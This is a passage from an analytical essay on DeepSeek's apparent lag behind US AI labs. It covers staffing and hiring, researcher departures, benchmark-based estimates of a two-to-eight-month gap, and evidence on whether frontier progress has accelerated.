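Caution about the technology seems to play no part in the gap. ChinaTalk noted that the dangers of AGI never came up in the four hours. If DeepSeek's founder were keeping the company behind the frontier for safety, he would have had an obvious opportunity to say so, if only because his investors would be paying for the delay.

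### AI that speeds up AI research

Liang also told investors that AI can accelerate AI research. DeepSeek wants each new model to be useful to its own developers first, so that they can build the next one sooner, and he called this the fastest route to AGI. To check whether this works, DeepSeek's researchers collected about 200 difficult tasks from more than 50 of its engineers and kept 30 as a test, according to the V4 report. V4-Pro passed 67% of them, compared with 70% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 80% for the strongest model they tried. They also asked 85 of the company's developers and researchers whether V4-Pro was ready to be their main coding model, and 52% said yes, 39% leaned towards yes, and fewer than 9% said no.

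Liang thinks AI still lacks continual learning, the ability to keep learning on the job as a new employee does over the first two months. He thinks a model with this ability could develop its own successors and later help build robots. But DeepSeek has not found a method that works, and he believes nobody else has either.

These beliefs should make trailing less attractive. If AI tools double the speed of research at a leading company, a follower that stays six months behind is missing as much progress as used to take a year. If the follower's models are weaker, it gets less help from them and falls further behind, even if its staff are just as good. Anyone who expects this and wants to build AGI has a strong reason to close the gap early.

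Two of Liang's other beliefs help explain his calm. He expects the acceleration to be gradual and probably long, with no single moment after which the leader can't be caught. He also thinks the search for continual learning takes ideas and hardly any chips. The Low Down translates his name for this search as "having a lucky dip", because anyone can reach in and nobody knows who will pull something out. If he is right, DeepSeek could be six months behind on today's methods and still find the next one first.

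## Staff numbers and hiring records

McCarty's headcount of 300 seems fairly accurate. But on 25 June 2026, fifteen days after his post, DeepSeek announced that it was working to at least double the size of every department. His claim that the company did not care to grow "just yet" was out of date by then, and it probably wasn't quite true even on the day of his visit.

### How many people work at DeepSeek

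DeepSeek is a private company and seldom says how many people it employs. The last fairly reliable public figure was about 160, from the Financial Times in March 2025, according to *500亿融资刚到账，梁文锋就要干掉DeepSeek的“杀手锏* on the Chinese technology site 钛媒体. Yicai's *Chinese AI Unicorn DeepSeek Is on the Hunt for 150 Engineers* attributes the same number to Liang and adds that the company has not disclosed a newer one.

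Estimates of DeepSeek's staff in the first half of 2026 range from 200 to 300. labindex's *DeepSeek Before V4* (2026), a summary of a Chinese article from about March, put the total at about 200 people, at least 100 of them in research. 姜 (2026), in *DeepSeek成立以来规模最大扩招，意味着什么？*, cited a person close to DeepSeek who said in late June that the staff had never exceeded 200. White heard a figure of about 300 in May, so if 姜's source was right, hiring during the spring can't explain the difference.

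The author lists of DeepSeek's papers support the higher number. Tech Buzz China's *DeepSeek’s Bet That Efficiency Can Compete With Scale* counted 391 authors on 27 technical papers and found that 25 of them had left. That would leave 366 people, more than any estimate of the staff. Some of them were presumably interns or outside collaborators, and others may have left unnoticed, but 200 still looks low for the whole staff.

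The totals most likely differ because people counted differently. DeepSeek accepts interns in every kind of job and likes to turn them into employees, so counting them could change the total considerably, but none of the sources specifies whether it did. The figures probably exclude High-Flyer's staff, because labindex treats the hedge fund as a separate organisation that DeepSeek has outgrown. They probably include the Beijing office, because if McCarty's 300 covered only the building in Hangzhou, the whole company would be far bigger than anyone else has reported.

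Other AI companies' headcounts are given below for comparison. Those for Chinese companies come from *DeepSeek今年将扩招到1000人* (2026), an article on the news site 凤凰网 (Ifeng).

| Company | Staff | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | About 300 | May and June 2026 | White, McCarty |
| Moonshot | About 300 | September 2026 | 凤凰网 |
| Z.ai | About 1,000 | September 2026 | 凤凰网 |
| Anthropic | About 2,500 | March 2026 | 钛媒体 |
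| OpenAI | About 4,500 | March 2026 | 钛媒体 |

The number for Z.ai is an outside estimate, but close to the 883 employees reported in the company's 2025 prospectus. The American figures are several months old and probably too low. On these numbers, OpenAI had about fifteen times as many people as DeepSeek. This ratio overstates the difference in research strength, because OpenAI also employs people to sell its products and support customers, while DeepSeek has hardly any such staff.

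### The hiring campaign

The recruiting began well before McCarty's visit. On 24 March Bloomberg's *DeepSeek’s Latest Job Postings Highlight Pivot to Agentic AI* (2026) reported 17 new openings, many for work on agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks with little human intervention. That month Cui Tianyi, who had co-founded a trading firm in Hong Kong, joined DeepSeek to run a new team called Harness. A harness is the software around a model that lets it use tools and work through a task. Cui described the team's product as a competitor to Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code.

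By early June DeepSeek was also recruiting civil engineers for its own gigawatt-scale data centre, according to a 9 June headline in the list of related stories beside 杨's *DeepSeek 开启“倍增”式扩招* on the financial site Wallstreetcn. A gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. The ninth was a Tuesday and may have been the day McCarty was in the building.

On 21 June Cui wrote on social media that his team was still very short of people, and that he was interviewing every day and putting up small advertisements everywhere. DeepSeek's announcement about doubling its workforce came four days later, at 9.35 pm. It listed 33 kinds of job in Beijing and Hangzhou, in seven categories, ranging from computing clusters and training data to law, purchasing and office administration. 姜 called it the largest public recruitment since DeepSeek's founding. The company also wanted researchers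 for continual learning, the problem Liang considers most important, and people of extraordinary ability in any field. It wrote that "humanity is on the eve of AGI", as translated in *China’s DeepSeek to at Least Double Workforce in Race to AGI* (Liu, 2026).

The money for the hiring came from the funding round that had closed nine days earlier. Caixin's *DeepSeek Plans Major Hiring Spree After $7.4 Billion Funding Round* (2026) linked the hiring to that round.

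Cui's September advertisement for 150 engineers was therefore the second large hiring wave. Tao (2026) pointed out in *DeepSeek to hire 150 engineers as AI race shifts to systems, applications*, published in the state-owned Global Times, that unlike the first wave, it asked for two to ten years of experience and offered no research jobs. Cui explained that DeepSeek's data, machines, training runs, users and requests were all increasing sharply. The company needed people to upgrade its back-end systems and rewrite some of them.

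On the day the September openings made the news, 凤凰网 reported that DeepSeek meant to reach 1,000 staff during 2026. The figure came from one unnamed investor, so it is weak evidence for the exact number, but it fits with DeepSeek's public promise to double and its continued advertising. In late October, 凤凰网's *知情人士：DeepSeek大举扩充团队，梁文锋长期在北京租房住* (2026) cited several people familiar with DeepSeek who said it was expanding very fast. One said DeepSeek was presenting investors with a growth plan that included a much larger team. TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly ramps up hiring as it maps out new growth plans* (2026) reported this in English the same day.

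Neither October report gives a headcount. The 1,000 figure is a target, and the most recent estimates of DeepSeek's actual staff, 200 to 300, date from before the campaign.

### Epoch AI's count of job postings

Epoch AI's *What we learned from 1,604 Chinese AI job postings* (Wu, Denain and Ho, 2026) draws on the jobs that DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax, Z.ai, ByteDance and Alibaba were advertising on 23 June, between Cui's appeal and the announcement. Its premise is that a company has to describe the skills it needs in order to find the right people, and so reveals some of its plans and constraints.

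DeepSeek had 47 of the 1,604 postings, one of them in sales. Wu and colleagues also checked each company for eight kinds of work, including robotics, voice, image and video generation, and AI for science. DeepSeek was hiring for two, coding and role-play, the fewest of the six companies. Alibaba was hiring for all eight. Another DeepSeek posting was for a data centre job in Inner Mongolia, which supports the June headline about construction.

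If each of the 47 postings was for a single job and DeepSeek filled them all, a staff of 300 would grow by about 16%. But one posting can cover many jobs. The 150 places that Cui advertised in September fell under two job titles. A posting can also advertise for a replacement for somebody who has left, or stay online after the job is filled. Epoch's count of 47 comes from a single day, so it can't measure growth. Comparing it with Bloomberg's 17 can't either, because Bloomberg was describing a batch of new advertisements and Epoch counted everything that was open.

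The job postings are even weaker evidence of motive, because a company needs engineers whether it wants to overtake OpenAI or only to stop its servers from failing.

### Was McCarty wrong about growth?

He may have been right. "Just yet" implies that growth would come later, and the obvious reason to wait was that the investors' money was still days away. DeepSeek can hardly have decided to double every department, and written up 33 kinds of job, entirely in the two weeks after his post. His hosts ran the data and infrastructure departments, so someone had probably already asked them how many people they would need. They may have told him that the company would stay small for now, knowing that it would soon grow.

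The hiring that was already going on counts against this reading. Cui's team was short of people throughout the spring. The construction jobs suggest that the infrastructure department was expanding too, though the remark might seem more likely to hold there. At best, the sentence described how some people at DeepSeek felt in early June, and it was misleading about the company. Digg's version, that there were "no plans" to increase headcount, was wrong.

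If "just yet" lasted about two weeks, the "for now" in the more famous sentence is weak evidence of DeepSeek's policy months later.

DeepSeek's hiring doesn't prove that it is trying to close the gap. If the American companies are speeding up, DeepSeek may need twice the staff just to stay six months behind them. Much of the September recruitment was for serving users and supporting agent software, although some of those engineers were to work on the research platform. Still, DeepSeek chose to grow. Moonshot stayed at about 300 people even after its Kimi K3 model became a great success, according to 凤凰网, and DeepSeek could have done the same if it had been comfortable with its size and position.

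### How so few people can build leading models

DeepSeek's staff can be small partly because the company has no robotics group and few salespeople, and until this year it offered little besides its models and a basic chatbot. Most of the research staff work in three groups of a few dozen people each, on model architecture, infrastructure and data. labindex describes only two ranks in research, Liang and everyone else. Liang attends every team's meetings, and most weekly meetings are open to people from other teams. 姜's source said that more than a hundred people can share a single technical document, so that everyone sees what everyone else is doing.

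An arrangement like this needs much less management, but it depends on having a small staff, since one man can sit in on the meetings of a hundred researchers but not of a thousand people.

Liang leaves half of his employees' working time free and sets no numerical targets for the other half, according to remarks quoted in *Despite China’s 996 culture, DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng says his workers don’t* (Royle, 2026). The article wrongly describes the investor meeting where he spoke as a session with staff. "No one manages them," he said. According to labindex, most people go home between six and seven in the evening. Liang argues that nobody does good work for more than six to eight hours a day, and that tired researchers waste scarce computing time on badly chosen experiments. This makes sense for a company short of chips, because an extra hour of work is worth little if no machine is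 free to run the result on.

The free time has produced at least one important technique, multi-head latent attention, which cuts the memory a model needs for text it has already processed. It started as a young researcher's own idea. DeepSeek saw that it was promising and quickly assigned people and computing power to it, according to 钛媒体.

DeepSeek has also relied on people with little experience. Before 2025 it hardly ever hired anyone who had worked elsewhere. Of 172 researchers who contributed to its first three generations of models, more than 70% were under 30, and more than 70% had no doctorate. Other Chinese labs hire young people too. Wu and colleagues found that technical jobs at the Chinese companies required an average of 1.6 years of experience, compared with 5.5 at American ones. They counted jobs for new graduates as requiring none, which accounts for a good part of the difference.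 Among postings that state a number of years, the Chinese average is 3.4.

Finally, a small lab can use what others have made. DeepSeek writes some of its lowest-level chip software in TileLang, a programming language that came out of Peking University, and dozens of labs have adopted DeepSeek's own published methods. Such borrowing is one reason staff numbers make any follower look more efficient than it is. DeepSeek's headcount doesn't include the people at OpenAI who first showed that reasoning models work, though R1 owed something to them.

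### What DeepSeek went without

A staff of this size left some work undone. DeepSeek long put little effort into post-training, the stage in which developers take a model already trained on a mass of text and teach it to follow instructions and carry out tasks. 凤凰网 reported in September that Liang had considered this a job for big companies, but that DeepSeek was hurrying to catch up and had made recruiting for post-training a priority. The neglect may help explain why V4 did worse at agentic coding than at reasoning. DeepSeek also updated its models less often than its rivals. Labindex counted five versions aimed at agents and coding from Z.ai between early 2025 and March 2026, four from MiniMax and three from Moonshot.

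In small teams, highly paid people also end up doing routine work. In the leaked transcript, as The Low Down translates it, Liang says half of the company's core researchers are labelling data, meaning they write or mark the examples a model learns from. He says DeepSeek could not afford as much high-quality labelling as it needed, whether it hired outsiders or did the work itself. American labs can buy this work. If Liang's "half" is even roughly accurate, considerably fewer people at DeepSeek were free to look for new methods than the headcount suggests.

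### Departures and poaching

DeepSeek has about 300 employees, so each departure hurts it more than it would hurt a company of 4,500, and its researchers have become valuable to competitors. At least five important researchers had left by June 2026. Guo Daya, the first author of the R1 paper, went to ByteDance for a package reportedly worth close to 100 million yuan ($14 million) a year. Tencent hired Wang Bingxuan, a core author of DeepSeek's first language model. Luo Fuli, who had helped develop V2, now leads the team that builds Xiaomi's MiMo models.

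DeepSeek has lost a modest share of its staff. Tech Buzz China counted 25 departures among 391 authors over the company's history, or 6.4%. Two of the 15 researchers named most often on the papers for the first three generations of models have left. That is 13%, about double the overall share, but one departure more or fewer would change it a lot. Tech Buzz China thinks DeepSeek has retained its staff remarkably well, which seems right given how much money its rivals can offer.

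Liang had named team stability as the biggest risk, but he also told investors that the shortage of AI talent was temporary, because the industry can train large numbers of people within two or three years. The two statements are compatible if he thinks engineers are generally easy to replace, except those who have built several models together.

Liang tried to deal with the problem through the funding round. DeepSeek had never had a market valuation, and employees had begun to wonder what their share agreements were worth, especially as Z.ai and MiniMax went public and their share prices rose. The round put a price on those shares. Liang also required investors not to poach DeepSeek's staff or finance companies that employees leave to start. This binds Tencent, which had hired Wang before it invested. ByteDance and Xiaomi are not among the investors that 姜 names, so they probably remain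 free to make offers to the people DeepSeek is now hiring.

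## How far behind DeepSeek's models measure

McCarty's "~6 months" is the part of his post that outsiders can check against test results. V4-Pro was DeepSeek's flagship when he visited, and estimates based on tests range from about two to eight months behind the best US models at its release. His figure was therefore reasonable, but the longest estimate came from the evaluation that included private questions, which DeepSeek had the least chance to prepare for.

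### Reading a lag off the scores

To measure a lag, an evaluator takes the follower's score on a test and finds how much earlier the leader first reached that score. The scores below are invented.

| Date | Company | Score of new model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 January | Leader | 100 |
| 1 May | Leader | 120 |
| 1 September | Leader | 140 |
| 1 November | Follower | 120 |

The leader reached a score of 120 on 1 May and the follower reached it on 1 November, so the follower is six months behind. It is also 20 points below the leader's newest model. Both figures measure the same gap, but one can change without the other.

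With this method, a small difference in score can change the measured lag by months. If the follower had scored 121, one point higher, the leader's May model would have fallen short. The September model would have been the first to match it, and the lag would have been two months instead of six. Real companies also release models in jumps, so their measured lags can be just as sensitive. The error usually makes the follower look closer than it is, because the first leading model to match its score tends to exceed it.

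An evaluator can reduce the problem by drawing a line through the leader's scores and finding when the line crossed 121. The leader in the example gains five points a month, so its line crossed 121 about six days after 1 May, which makes the lag 5.8 months.

### Tests of DeepSeek's own models

CAISI ran the most careful test of V4-Pro in April 2026 and published the results on 1 May. It found the model about level with GPT-5, which OpenAI had released roughly eight months earlier.

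CAISI borrowed its method from school exams. It gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and assumes that the model solves the task with probability 1 / (1 + e^(δ − θ)). A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty therefore solves it half the time. CAISI then found the abilities and difficulties that best fit the results from 35 models and 16 benchmarks. It gave equal weight to five fields (hacking, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics) and scaled the scores so that 200 extra points triple a model's odds of solving a given task.

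These are some of the scores behind the estimate:

| Test | What it measures | V4-Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Difficult hacking challenges | 32% | 46% | 71% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Repairing software | 74% | 79% | 81% |
| PortBench (private) | Rewriting tools in another programming language | 44% | 60% | 78% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (semi-private) | Abstract puzzles | 46% | 63% | 79% |
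| GPQA-Diamond | Advanced science questions | 90% | 91% | 96% |
| OTIS-AIME-2025 | Contest mathematics | 97% | 92% | 100% |
| All fields combined | Points on CAISI's scale | 800 | 999 | 1260 |

V4-Pro beat Opus 4.6 at contest mathematics and nearly matched it in science, but was far behind on hacking, puzzles and PortBench. The combined scores imply that on a task V4-Pro solves half the time, Opus 4.6 would succeed about 75% of the time and GPT-5.5 about 93%.

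There are good reasons to trust this result. CAISI committed to its benchmarks in advance, so it could not pick the ones on which DeepSeek did badly. It ran V4-Pro with the settings DeepSeek recommends and reproduced DeepSeek's published GPQA-Diamond score to check its setup. V4-Pro's score of 800 has a margin of error of 28 points either way, or only about two weeks of American progress on this scale.

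The choice of tests matters far more than that. CAISI made a judgement in weighting five fields equally, and someone who needed a model only for mathematics would hardly notice a gap. CAISI also estimated the hacking score from a subset of the challenges. It is part of the US government, which might welcome a finding that American companies are well ahead, although its published method leaves little room for such bias.

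CAISI also judged that, on the benchmarks DeepSeek chose for its own report, V4-Pro was about as capable as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then two months old. DeepSeek's researchers had used their results to estimate a larger gap of three to six months.

The shortest published lag is 2.2 months, for V4-Pro. It comes from an interactive chart, *How far behind is open-source AI?*, which matches each leading open-weight model with the earliest closed model at the same level on the Intelligence Index, a score that the testing firm Artificial Analysis compiles from several benchmarks. The chart pairs V4-Pro with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. Its largest lag is also for a DeepSeek model, V3, which trailed Claude 3 Opus by 9.8 months in December 2024. Part of the difference between 2.2 months and CAISI's eight may come from the method of calculation. Matching single models is subject to the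 one-point problem, while CAISI fitted trend lines to the scores of the leading models.

METR, a research organisation that tests what AI models can do on their own, has evaluated DeepSeek's older models. In its *DeepSeek-R1 Evaluation Results* (2025), R1 did slightly better than OpenAI's o1-preview on a set of general tasks. That put R1 roughly at the frontier of September 2024, four months before R1 was released. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, used a different index and found almost the same lag of 130 days. METR also found that R1 was only marginally better than V3 at working independently. The training that made DeepSeek famous had improved the model's reasoning much more than its ability to carry out long tasks.

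METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, described in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR pays skilled professionals to do more than a hundred tasks, most of them in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It then runs an AI model on the same tasks and fits a curve to the model's successes and failures. The model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, at which the curve predicts it will succeed half the time. For GPT-5 this was about 2 hours and 17 minutes. The model usually finishes much faster than a person would.

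METR found that DeepSeek's mid-2025 models were about as capable by this measure as frontier models from late 2024, a lag of somewhat more than half a year. As of May 2026, METR's list of measured models included R1 and V3 but not V4.

| DeepSeek model | Measure | Matched level | Lag at release |
|---|---|---|---|
| V3, December 2024 | Intelligence Index (*How far behind is open-source AI?*) | Claude 3 Opus | 9.8 months |
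| R1, January 2025 | Progress Index (Raschka) | Not named | 4.3 months |
| R1, January 2025 | General autonomy tasks (METR) | Frontier of September 2024 | About 4 months |
| Models of mid-2025 | Time horizon (METR) | Frontier of late 2024 | Somewhat over half a year |
| V4-Pro, April 2026 | Intelligence Index (*How far behind is open-source AI?*) | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.2 months |
| V4-Pro, April 2026 | Five fields, some private tests (CAISI) | GPT-5 | About 8 months |

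When McCarty published his notes on 10 June, V4-Pro was nearly seven weeks old. Measuring the distance from the frontier on that day adds a month and a half to each of its lags, which gives a range of just under four months to nine and a half months, with six months close to the middle.

CAISI's evaluation can't show how far behind DeepSeek is now, because it predates V4.1-Flash, which DeepSeek released in September as a better model than V4-Pro.

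### Chinese and open-weight models as groups

Many widely quoted figures measure the lag of whichever Chinese or open-weight model is best at the time. DeepSeek's own lag is at least as large, since its models can't be ahead of the best model in their group. The difference hardly mattered in April, when DeepSeek's V4-Pro was the most capable Chinese model CAISI had tested. It has mattered more since. By June the best open-weight model on the Intelligence Index was Z.ai's GLM-5.2. In July Moonshot's Kimi K3 came third among all models on that index, well above earlier Chinese flagships, according to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026).

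Epoch AI combines dozens of benchmarks into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. According to Epoch AI, every model at the frontier of this index since 2023 has been American, and Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months. The gap has ranged from four to 14 months. Wang cited this estimate after her tour of the Chinese labs.

Edwards and Emberson (2026), in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, used the same index to compare open-weight models with closed ones. They found an average lag of four months since January 2026, up slightly from the three months Epoch had found the previous October. This is consistent with the seven-month average for China, which goes back to 2023 and so includes the years when the gap could exceed a year. The two groups also differ, because some Chinese models are closed and some open-weight models are American.

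The four-month figure may be too low. Epoch AI reported that the same models trailed by an average of 8 points, about the distance between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. It also found that the frontier has been rising by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, and at that rate, gaining 8 points takes nearly seven months. Faster progress in 2026 could explain some of the mismatch, but Epoch AI's earlier estimate had the same mismatch, with a lag of three months and a gap of 7 points. A more likely cause is the one-point problem, which shortens the lag in months but doesn't change the gap in points.

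The index scores are also imprecise. Epoch's 90% confidence intervals for o1-mini, o1, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro are about 3 to 5 points wide. At 14 points a year, that is two and a half to four months of progress, so the difference between a lag of four months and one of six is too small to mean much.

Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) fitted trends to METR's time-horizon data and estimated that open models were 4.4 months behind closed ones, which is close to Epoch's figure. The lag is longer for hacking. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* used a version of Epoch's index made up of cybersecurity tests, on which Z.ai's GLM-5.3 was the best open-weight model.

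Raschka's comparison is the most recent. For each open-weight model, he counts the days from when a closed model first matched or exceeded its score on Artificial Analysis's Progress Index, which keeps a common scale over time, to when the open model's weights became public. Several flagship open-weight models were roughly two to six months behind at release. On 3 December 2026, the leading open-weight model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, with a score of 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier, which was 64 days before Kimi's weights came out on 4 November. The best closed model on 3 December, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368.

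Dborin's half-joking article, *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* (2026), had coincidentally predicted that the gap would close on the same date. It extended the shrinking lag on the Intelligence Index in a straight line until it reached zero. Dborin also repeated the calculation for 18 separate benchmarks from Artificial Analysis, where the average lag had stayed almost flat, at just under five months, for the whole period. This flat average was a better guide than the straight line to zero, although Kimi K3.1 Pro did better than the average on Raschka's figures.

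### Why the estimates disagree

The tests measure different things, and DeepSeek does better on some than on others. Developers can also choose which results to publish. Moonshot, another Chinese company, reported results on 35 benchmarks for Kimi K3, which beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Claude Fable 5 on 12. Whether Moonshot appears ahead or behind in that table depends on which American model is used for comparison.

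Old tests stop separating good models from better ones. In CAISI's evaluation, V4-Pro scored only six percentage points below GPT-5.5 on GPQA-Diamond, but it got 10% of the questions wrong, compared with 4% for GPT-5.5. This is one reason to be wary of reports that the gap has vanished. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) concluded in April that the distance between the top US and Chinese models had "closed almost completely", and Caixin Global (2026) put the remaining difference at 2.7%. Converting a percentage difference in scores into months requires knowing how fast the leader's score was rising, and even the best models' scores rise slowly near the top of a scale. The research firm SemiAnalysis dealt with this by dividing the history of open models into eras and judging early ones by benchmarks that helped define the frontier at the time.

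When a test's questions are public, developers can also train a model on similar problems, and the questions themselves sometimes end up in the training data. Either raises the score by more than it raises the model's general ability. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found open models four to six months behind on nine public tests and eight to ten months behind on eight private ones. CAISI's figure of eight months for V4-Pro falls within the private range, and DeepSeek's own figure of three to six months is close to the public one.

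DeepSeek's extra lag on private tests probably reflects both real weakness at difficult work and preparation for public tests. In CAISI's software evaluation, V4-Pro scored 74% on the public SWE-Bench Verified and only 44% on the private PortBench, while GPT-5.5 lost just three points between the two. But two other US models also dropped sharply: OpenAI's small model GPT-5.4 mini fell from 73% to 41%, and Opus 4.6 from 79% to 60%. PortBench seems to be a harder test that weaker models do badly on, whichever country they come from. Private tests are often newer and harder, so these data can't separate the effect of difficulty from that of preparation.

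Dates are another source of disagreement. Evaluators normally use release dates, but companies finish and use models before they release them. If the leader holds a model back for longer than the follower does, the gap between releases understates the real lag. Suppose OpenAI released a model three months after finishing it. Six months after that release, DeepSeek released an equally capable model, which it had finished a month earlier. DeepSeek then reached that level eight months after OpenAI did. Raschka warns that labs may have reached the matching scores earlier with private models.

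Comparisons of released models may leave out the best American ones. OpenAI's published record of its training progress includes an internal model that is better than anything it has released. Liang's estimates of a year or more probably took such models into account. The lag between released models is what matters to DeepSeek's customers, who can't buy unreleased ones. But it understates how far behind DeepSeek is in a race to AGI, because a company can use its best model for research before anyone else has seen it.

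### What six months is worth

A lag in months doesn't show how much better the leader is. The time horizon, the length of task a model can complete, makes this easy to calculate because it has grown roughly exponentially. If the best models' time horizon doubles every D months, a leader L months ahead can handle tasks 2^(L/D) times as long as the follower can. With a six-month lag and a seven-month doubling time, the ratio is 2^(6/7), or about 1.8. If the doubling time shortens to four months, the same lag gives a ratio of about 2.8.

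In January 2026, METR estimated that the length of tasks AI models can complete had doubled every 131 days, or 4.3 months, since 2023. At that rate, the models of a company six months behind can complete tasks about 38% as long as the leader's can. Mozilla's fit for closed models gave a longer doubling time of 5.5 months. The table applies both doubling times to the lags people have measured or claimed.

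| Lag | Doubling every 7 months | Every 5.5 months (Mozilla) | Every 4.3 months (METR) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.2 months (V4-Pro, Intelligence Index) | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| 4 months (open-weight average, Epoch) | 1.5 | 1.7 | 1.9 |
| 6 months (McCarty's notes) | 1.8 | 2.1 | 2.6 |
| 8 months (V4-Pro, CAISI) | 2.2 | 2.7 | 3.6 |

METR's doubling time may be out of date. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warned in November, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that the abilities most relevant to AI research were also becoming harder to measure. If the doubling time had fallen to three and a half months by then, a six-month lag would mean a ratio of 3.3.

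Even when the ratio stays the same, the difference in hours keeps growing. If the leader's horizon is 8 hours and doubles every four months, a follower six months behind has a horizon of about 2.8 hours, a difference of a little over 5 hours. A year later the leader is at 64 hours and the follower at about 23, a difference of about 41. The follower is still six months behind, but the leader can now do tasks that would take a person more than a working week, while the follower can do tasks that would take about three days.

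Real models don't follow the curve exactly. CAISI found V4-Pro about level with GPT-5, and if that held for METR's tasks too, V4-Pro would have a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Mozilla gives Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 12 hours, more than five times as long, although METR added GPT-5 and Opus 4.6 to its list only about six months apart. Even the 4.3-month doubling time would predict a ratio of only 2.6 over that period. The comparison is rough, because V4-Pro's performance is uneven and METR considers its own measurements unreliable above 16 hours. But it suggests that a model described as "six months behind" can be much less capable.

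Mozilla's fit also shows how unreliable these trends can be when extended. It gives open models a doubling time of 3.9 months, against 5.5 for closed ones. If both rates continued, open models would close their 4.4-month lag in about 11 months and then overtake closed ones. That would be a remarkable change after years of trailing, and small errors in either rate would postpone it indefinitely.

### Has progress at the front sped up?

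In November 2026 OpenAI published data suggesting that a month of progress amounted to much more than it had a year earlier. The data, in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), show the pretraining loss of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. The loss measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better. The paper proposes this measure as a basis for shared safety standards.

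*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for METR, examines the losses of 13 models that OpenAI tested on a fixed sample of its own code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. At the new rate, six months of progress lowers the loss by 0.078, which would have taken about three and a half years at the old rate.

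Loss has been a poor guide to ability in the past, so staying six months behind OpenAI would not necessarily mean accepting a gap in ability seven times as large as before. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that loss changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, nearly three years apart, because OpenAI's progress in that period came almost entirely from later stages of training. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model practises tasks and learns from what works. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's loss curve in December and made the same point about what the measure leaves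 out.

The capability indexes have not broken their trends in the way the loss has. To explain this gap, METR researchers suggested on 5 December that models may differ in how well they use extra output, the text they write while working on a problem, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). METR presented this as a hypothesis in a research note that was reviewed less than its usual reports.

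The loss figures also have problems. The test sample OpenAI used was small, and Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI's older and newer models divide text into tokens differently, which may distort the comparison. The philosopher Toby Ord worried that the shape of the curve could be an artefact of measurement, though Mowshowitz doubts it.

gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives a more mundane explanation for the jump, arguing that OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for two years, then solved its problems around March 2026 and applied two years of accumulated research at once. On this account, the steep fall is mostly OpenAI catching up with where it might have been, and is weak evidence of how fast other American companies are moving. It also can't go on for long, because OpenAI will run out of accumulated research to apply.

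METR found a smaller acceleration when it studied Anthropic. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) reports METR's conclusion that capabilities there were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. At that rate, six months of progress now equals about a year at the earlier pace, with a range of eight months to a year and a half. Outsiders can't fully check this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

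In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread of short posts begun in 2024, nostalgebraist (2024) offered a less dramatic reading of METR's finding. OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. Each company may have sped up once, for the same reason. Epoch AI also links the earlier acceleration to reasoning models. It found a speed-up in three of the four capability measures it examined, but not in the fourth, a coding test that allows models only five attempts and no outside tools. If nostalgebraist is right, the pace at the frontier has doubled since early 2024 but is no longer increasing.

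A doubling is a more believable estimate than a sevenfold increase because it is based on what models can do. Even a doubling changes the meaning of McCarty's sentence, because staying six months behind takes effort at the faster pace. A company that relaxed there would soon fall much further behind. On CAISI's scale, V4-Pro matched a model from August 2025, before Anthropic's acceleration and the break in OpenAI's loss curve, so DeepSeek had not yet reproduced any of the faster progress.

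### Scores and intentions

Benchmarks can show whether the gap was about six months, but not whether anyone at DeepSeek wanted it, because a model gets the same score whether its makers couldn't improve it or chose not to.

DeepSeek's lag on the Intelligence Index fell from 9.8 months for V3 to 2.2 months for V4-Pro. A company aiming to stay a fixed distance behind should show a fairly steady lag, so this looks more like a company getting as close as it can with each release. The evidence is weak, because DeepSeek doesn't control when American companies release their models, and a point or two on the index could have moved either number by months.

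A steady lag would not have proved that DeepSeek was aiming for one. Dborin's average lag over 18 benchmarks stayed near five months for about two years, but it tracked the best open-weight models from any developer. Those developers compete with one another and had no reason to agree on a distance from the frontier.

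## Whether the gap is chosen or imposed

DeepSeek trails mainly because it has far fewer chips than the American companies. The shortage was partly due to US export controls and partly DeepSeek's own doing, since other Chinese companies obtained many more chips and DeepSeek took no outside money until 2026.

### The case for a chosen gap

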